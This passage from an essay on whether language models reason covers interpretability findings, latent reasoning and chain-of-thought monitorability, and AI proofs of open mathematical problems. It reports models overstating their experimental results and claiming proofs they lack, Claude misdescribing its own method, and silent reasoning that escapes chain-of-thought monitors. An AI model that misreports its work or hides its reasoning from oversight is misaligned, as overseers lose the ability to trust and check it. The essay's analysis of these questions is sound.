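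The network solved nearly all new problems of the lengths it had trained on, and many longer ones. Its solutions almost never calculated a quantity the question did not require. To write such a solution, the network must identify which quantities matter by the first line, which a person would usually do by working backwards from the question.

Ye and colleagues found that, before the network wrote anything, probes of its internal state could predict with about 99 percent accuracy whether a given quantity was needed to answer the question. The probes did much worse on a network with random parameters, so they were not solving the problems themselves. When the question came last, the network had already computed which quantities depended on which before it reached the question.

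They did not test whether changing this activity would change the solution, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, but the network's mistakes provide indirect evidence. When the network calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe often showed that the network had already wrongly marked that quantity as needed.

Depth also mattered more than size. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters. This fits a process that works backwards from the question, layer by layer. But these networks were trained only on such problems, each with a solution that had no unnecessary steps. This sort of planning is far less useful for predicting ordinary text, so a chatbot may not have learned it.

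### Sums from partial rules

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two parallel calculations to get 95. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5.

This works for a simple reason. If $s$ is the correct sum and $\hat{s}$ the estimate, the last digit settles the answer whenever

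$$|\hat{s} - s| < 5,$$

because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Here 95 is 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. They suggest that Claude learned to add and to describe addition through different parts of its training. Claude gave this account after answering, so the example does not show that the steps a model writes before its answer are equally unreliable.

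The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers substituted the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998. Claude had therefore learned an operation that it could use in different contexts, rather than a separate answer for every sum. It could also use one result to reach another. The features for 4 + 5 usually led to the answer 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3, where the text shows that a multiplication follows, they contributed to the answer 27 instead.

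Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues interpret similar findings less favourably in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They traced most of the arithmetic to about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer. Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. For 226 − 68 = 158, one might make results between 150 and 180 more likely, and another might do the same for results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. The model combines many such rules, none sufficient alone, and usually gets the right answer. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy on it more than switching off other important neurons did.

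Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. The evidence about Claude is compatible with this, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are also partial rules. But unlike heuristics in the everyday sense, these rules can together determine the answer exactly.

Millière and Rathkopf accept unfamiliar methods as long as they are general, so by their standard it matters how widely Claude's method of addition applies. It works for all two-digit numbers if its estimates are close enough, but it is insufficient for long numbers, because an estimate and a last digit leave the digits in between unknown. To add long numbers, a model that uses this method would have to write out the steps or learn another method, which may be one reason why accuracy in the multiplication tests fell as the numbers grew.

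### Which training documents matter

Laura Ruis and colleagues approached the question from the training data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The ideal experiment would be to train a model again with slightly more weight, $\varepsilon$, on one document $d$, and see how the probability of its answer changes:

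$$I(d) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \varepsilon} \ln p_{\varepsilon}(\text{answer})\right|_{\varepsilon = 0}.$$

Doing this for millions of documents would be far too expensive, so they used a mathematical approximation.

One study compared 40 factual questions with 40 that required calculation, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 training documents that most influenced the model's response 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. The answers to the calculation questions almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, although some appeared elsewhere in the sample of training documents.

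The documents that influenced the calculations tended to show a method instead, such as a formula for the slope or a program that computes it. A document that helped with one slope question usually also helped with slope questions that had different numbers. For factual questions, a document's influence on one question was a poor predictor of its influence on another.

The 5 million documents were a small part of the training data, so the answers to the calculation questions could have been in documents outside the sample. But the same was true of the answers to the factual questions, and those often appeared in the sample.

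This is good evidence against the idea that the models looked up finished answers. It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", in which a model builds an answer from similar examples, since a model could retrieve a method and fill in new numbers, much as people do with a textbook formula. The questions were also simple. The models wrote out their steps, so the study does not show what happens when a model answers without doing so.

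### Solving problems without writing anything

In 2026 researchers became more interested in how much a model can work out silently, partly because companies rely on the chain of thought to monitor their models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

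$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3.

A plausible reason for the link is that people often write a result without the working. A network that has to predict such a result has no written steps to use, so training rewards it for doing the calculation in a single pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence of a strong correlation and argues that improving perplexity reliably increases this ability. A correlation between models cannot establish that alone, because models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters and training data.

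OpenAI found that some changes to a network's architecture also help. One candidate is recurrent depth, or repeated passes through the same layers. It gives a network another chance to process information, as Biran and colleagues did by copying activity back to an earlier layer. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few passes it favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer. Its parameters stayed the same, and it wrote no text between passes.

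Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which uses recurrent depth, can often answer relatively easy problems directly and writes shorter chains of thought than earlier models on hard ones. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20 percent of the tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would solve about 68 percent (odds of 2.15).

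In response to concerns about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limits how many operations Astra can do one after another, but doubling the depth can matter a great deal when a problem divides into parts. In the cup problem, for example, doubling the number of layers lets a network that merges swaps in pairs handle far more than twice as many swaps.

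The scores of Astra and Gemini 3 Pro don't show whether the models found their answers through steps like those from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The experiments that altered intermediate results used Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models from 2024 or earlier, mostly on questions with two or three steps. Newer models may take more steps of the same kind, or they may have learned methods that nobody has yet traced. A direct test would be to find the 86 inside a model that answers "radon", change it to 79, and see whether the answer becomes "gold".

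## Proofs of open problems, and what each side says now

In July 2025 reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new to the contestants but the people who set them already know the answers. A year later, according to AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored full marks. By then AI systems had begun to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. The table lists four of the best-known results.

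| Date in 2026 | Result | Who or what found the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | An internal OpenAI model |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" under an outside force | About 10,000 agents running on a newer OpenAI model |
| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is true | A startup's research system running an Anthropic model |
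| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude |

The unit distance proof is the most useful of these for judging what a model can do by itself, because no person took part between the question and the answer.

### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points in a plane. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. A large square grid gives about $2n$ pairs.

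In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Each point has four neighbours at a distance of 1, eight at a distance of $\sqrt{5}$, since $5 = 1^2 + 2^2$, and sixteen at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, since 65 is both $1^2 + 8^2$ and $4^2 + 7^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ therefore gives each point sixteen neighbours at a distance of 1.

The best distances come from multiplying primes such as 5, 13, 17, 29 and 37, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. With these five primes a point has 128 neighbours, and the grid needs more than a million points. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than $n$, at a rate of

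$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the exponent slowly falls back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and most experts agreed with him.

The doubling comes from splitting each prime into two factors, for example $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$, where $i$ is the square root of −1, and choosing one of them. OpenAI's model used larger number systems, in which a prime can split into $f$ such pairs, which gives $2^f$ choices. It kept a fixed set of $t$ primes and let $f$ grow.

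Each point in this construction has $f$ coordinates, and each coordinate is itself a point in a plane. The choices produce many shifts that move every coordinate by a distance of exactly 1. Keeping only one coordinate gives a set of points in an ordinary plane, where points related by one of these shifts are still exactly 1 apart.

Some of the choices go to waste. The loss is at most a factor of $h$, the class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails in the number system. If $h$ is no larger than $H^f$ for some fixed $H$, the number of shifts is at least

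$$\frac{2^{tf}}{h} \ge e^{\gamma f}, \qquad \gamma = t \ln 2 - \ln H.$$

With enough primes, $\gamma$ is positive and the number of shifts grows exponentially with $f$. The number of points grows at most exponentially too, so that $n \le e^{Bf}$ for some constant $B$. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* derives from this that the number of pairs is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, e^{\gamma f/2} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{1 + \gamma/(2B)}.$$

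The extra term in the exponent no longer shrinks as $n$ grows, so the conjecture is false. The argument requires number systems with ever larger $f$ in which the same primes split and the same $H$ works. The model got them from a theory by Golod and Shafarevich that number theorists already knew well.

The improvement is small. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and got an exponent of about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the seven, soon raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

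### What OpenAI gave the model and what it published

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or combined it with software that searches through proof strategies. It tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, including this one.

Another AI had written the prompt, which defined the problem, called for either a proof or a disproof without favouring one, and specified that partial progress would not count. People examined the answer only after an automated grading system had judged it very likely correct. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, names Lijie Chen as the OpenAI researcher who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney as the first people to verify the proof. Mathematicians outside OpenAI then confirmed it.

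OpenAI published the model's final answer word for word. It did not release the chain of thought, which seems to have run to hundreds of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the company published a "rewritten summary" that two experts had prepared with Codex, another OpenAI model.

Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the edited version, writes in the remarks that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. He says the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial one. If that is accurate, the model's next step depended on what it had just found, as in Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as search. But an editor shortening hundreds of pages will naturally keep the parts that contributed to the result, so the edited version may make the search look more orderly than it was.

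### How new the idea was

Number theorists had already built the required number systems and used a similar counting argument for another purpose. The new step was to apply them to this problem while letting $f$ grow without limit.

Sawin explains why people had missed this step. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and use more and more primes. This gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so the result doesn't suggest that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

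Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine of them would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. That may be true, but someone would first have had to assemble the right experts and persuade them that it was worth trying to disprove a conjecture they believed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, counts these obstacles among the main reasons nobody had solved the problem.

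Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose the shortest hint from which an expert could reconstruct the proof is $k$ bits long, and the expert then needs time $T$. Without the hint, the expert could try all $2^k$ possible hints, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + T.$$

The hint "Look for a counterexample" contains about one bit of information, or somewhat more when almost everyone expects a proof. Gowers guesses that the whole hint for this problem would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture. There are about a million possible 20-bit hints, too many for a person to try but perhaps not for a machine. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, since a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He still called the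 result a milestone, and would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a person had written it.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agrees that the model invented nothing "fundamentally new", while Shankar credits it with an original and ingenious idea. Both descriptions fit a proof that applies a known theory where nobody had managed to use it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

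### Ten thousand agents and 17 million lines of code

OpenAI found its next famous proof very differently. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started work on 1 September after its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Millennium problems had been solved.

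Quanta Magazine describes a group of 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents proved that solutions to the equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the company verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By OpenAI's count, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. The effort cost millions of dollars. Mathematicians disagree about the credit because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had unpublished work on related equations. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI denies having seen that work.

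This result is weaker evidence than the unit distance proof of what a single model can do. People chose the problem and directed the search, and thousands of agents could try different approaches and correct one another. If the agents also used Lean along the way, no single agent had to be reliable. The rumour was a hint in Gowers's sense, since it suggested that the remaining problems might be within reach. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Bloom making a similar remark about the conjecture he helped disprove, that knowing something might be possible makes people willing to try harder.

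In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, according to *The Quantum Insider*. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reports that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have understood it.

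Nobody yet understands all of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and by the end Claude was well ahead of him. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after Alpöge released it, specialists from the Lean community confirmed that it was correct and that it proved the right statement.

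This proof could become the best evidence about whether AI can go beyond known ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. OpenAI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the October proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different at first glance. Mathematicians will have to turn the code into arguments they can follow before they can tell how much of it is new. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even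 Alpöge found some of the mathematics beyond him.

### What a new proof rules out

A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. For the unit distance problem, the training data probably supported the wrong answer, because most people who wrote about the conjecture believed it. A model that repeated the common view would have tried to prove the conjecture.

A model that appears to solve a less famous problem may be recalling a published solution. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, someone found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof found no earlier solution, though they did find related ideas in the literature, which the model had not credited.

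The proofs are strong evidence for the second claim in the first section, that models can solve new problems, at least in mathematics. They are stronger evidence than the tests with altered names and numbers, because a sceptic cannot point to thousands of similar problems with published solutions. The models may still have combined known methods, but human mathematicians usually do the same.

These proofs don't show how often models succeed. Epoch AI points out that companies announce their successes and not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. Google DeepMind did publish a success rate in May 2026, when its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent. DeepMind researchers had earlier studied 700 problems and reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. A low success rate on problems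 that mathematicians had failed to solve is hardly evidence that a model cannot reason, but it means someone has to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. Wood warns that models often claim to have a proof when they don't, and that convincing a person may be easier for them than being right.

The proofs also do not show what happened inside the networks. The unit distance proof depends on a long series of results that build on one another, so the model could hardly have produced it without storing some of them in its chain of thought. Outsiders cannot check this by altering a step in the chain of thought, because they have neither the model nor the original text.

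Some researchers attribute much of the success to other software. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London says he now thinks the believers in deep learning were "more right" than he once thought. But he adds that the systems behind recent proofs are language models connected to tools that follow explicit logical rules, a combination he had long recommended. That description fits the September and November proofs, for which Lean at least checked the result, but not OpenAI's account of the unit distance proof. When Quanta asked Bubeck whether Lean had checked that model's work, he replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

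### Research that a computer cannot check

A program like Lean can often check whether a proof is correct. Models did worse in 2026 on some parts of research where success is harder to check or takes costly experiments to measure.

In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test that asked two models to invent a method for training language models as good as a recent human invention that neither had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

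In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Chance agreement is about 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. So there is no sign of the steady improvement that models have shown in mathematics.

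*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found the opposite on a related skill. Claude Opus 5.5 chose which experiments to run on eight research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. The model saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas in *TASTE* it had to predict an expert's opinion without feedback. Experts also disagree with one another about proposals, so some of the models' disagreements with them may not be errors. But the contrast suggests that models do best when they can try something and see whether it worked.

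### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati, Mitchell, Linzen and Bubeck gave Quanta their views for its July 2026 essay, after the unit distance proof but before the September and November proofs.

Kambhampati acknowledges the achievement. He told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", and he accepts that newer models can carry out longer tasks than the models of 2025 could. He still attributes their success to approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, a model has learned from a vast number of worked solutions, and reinforcement learning has rewarded it for imitating steps that end in a correct result. It can then assemble a plausible solution, which a checker accepts or rejects.

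If this view is right, progress will be fastest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and slower in tasks like judging proposals. The view also fits the experiments in which Kambhampati's group trained networks on irrelevant steps without reducing their accuracy.

The unit distance proof is harder to explain as retrieval. A model could retrieve the theory of Golod and Shafarevich, but not the decision to use it here or the way to combine it with a lattice of points. If retrieval includes finding a theory in a distant field, adapting it to an old problem and working out the details correctly, it covers much of what mathematicians call reasoning. To distinguish the two, Kambhampati would have to name a result that retrieval could not produce. His hypothesis does make one testable prediction, that accuracy should fall as problems become less like the training data.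 The tests with disguised planning problems confirmed this for earlier models, although the drop became smaller as models improved.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Mitchell has changed her mind about how far the approach could go. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview from July 2026, she says that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images would lead to today's systems. About five years earlier, she had said that such machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. She explains that she meant a system built to play one Atari game. Language models are trained on almost everything, so in a sense they have nothing to transfer, and outsiders can't tell which problems are new to them.

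Mitchell calls it creative to bring two unexpected things together and make them work, as the unit distance proof did. But the proof reminds her of a program that Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago, which combined mathematical concepts in hundreds of ways. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wonders how many wrong paths OpenAI's model took and how it recognized the right one.

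Unlike Lenat's program, OpenAI's model delivered a complete and correct proof, and another AI picked it out before any person read it. In Shankar's account, the model itself recognized the crucial idea. Mitchell's question about the wrong paths remains open, because answering it would require the original chain of thought.

Her main concern is whether models reach their answers in a way that will also work elsewhere. "You want the right answer for the right reason," she told Quanta, so that people can trust a system when its output is hard to verify. She points out that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but similar success in other fields did not follow. Understanding AI raised the same possibility after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing that models might still struggle to plan a wedding even if they could solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

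### Failures that remain

In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus maintains the view he first published in 2012, that deep learning had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He argues that enormous spending has not solved the problem, and cites the 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman as evidence. He does give the successes some credit. In 2025 he and Davis wrote that even very successful mathematicians may mention an olympiad gold medal on their CVs for the rest of their lives.

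The strongest version of his argument is that someone who has understood a rule of logic can apply it whatever the subject and wording. Song and colleagues collect many cases in which language models fail to do this. Models change their answers when the same facts come in a different order. Earlier information in a text also interferes with models' use of later updates far more than with people's. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether it could work out what another person believes. o1-mini solved many of the standard problems, but small changes to them still caused errors.

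The survey supports a narrower conclusion than Marcus draws. It states that it does not aim to settle whether models reason as people do. It set out to collect failures, so it cannot show how common they are, and many of the models it covers were out of date, as in the BERT papers that Bowman criticized. Some of the failures also occur in people, who give different answers when the order or framing of the facts changes, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

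Linzen requires a system to apply an algorithm reliably. This criterion avoids the argument about the word "reasoning" and explains how the proofs and the failures can both be real. An agent that solves one open problem in forty can transform mathematics if a checker catches the failed attempts, but it would be too unreliable for accounting.

### The case for reasoning

Bubeck told Quanta that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would". As evidence he cited its chain of thought, which he said anyone could read. But the public can read only the rewritten summary, and the experiments on faithfulness are a reason for caution even about the original. The result supports his case better, because the model had no outside help, found an idea that experts had missed and carried out a long argument correctly. That does not establish that it worked as a human would.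 Bubeck himself thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to argue about why they can do it.

A week after Apple published its puzzle results, Nathan Lambert defined reasoning in his newsletter Interconnects as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations (*The rise of reasoning machines*, 2025). This definition doesn't require reasoning to resemble human thought. Early inventors tried to fly by copying birds' flapping wings, but aeroplanes turned out to work differently. Lambert thinks human reasoning is similarly an inspiration for AI rather than a standard.

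He grants that text that looks like reasoning doesn't prove that a model reasons, since a trivial program could produce it. He bases his case on models' use of such text to solve real problems. He also grants that the models of 2025 hallucinated and had little sense of what they did and didn't know. But he argues that individual failures cannot prove that an ability is absent. A student who gives up on a hard exam, for example, may still be able to reason.

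Lambert's argument is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the Tower of Hanoi that models cannot reason at all, but it doesn't address Linzen's question of how reliably they reason. The argument also depends on real successes, and in June 2025 a sceptic could still suspect that the models had seen something close to each problem they solved. That suspicion is much harder to maintain after the unit distance proof.
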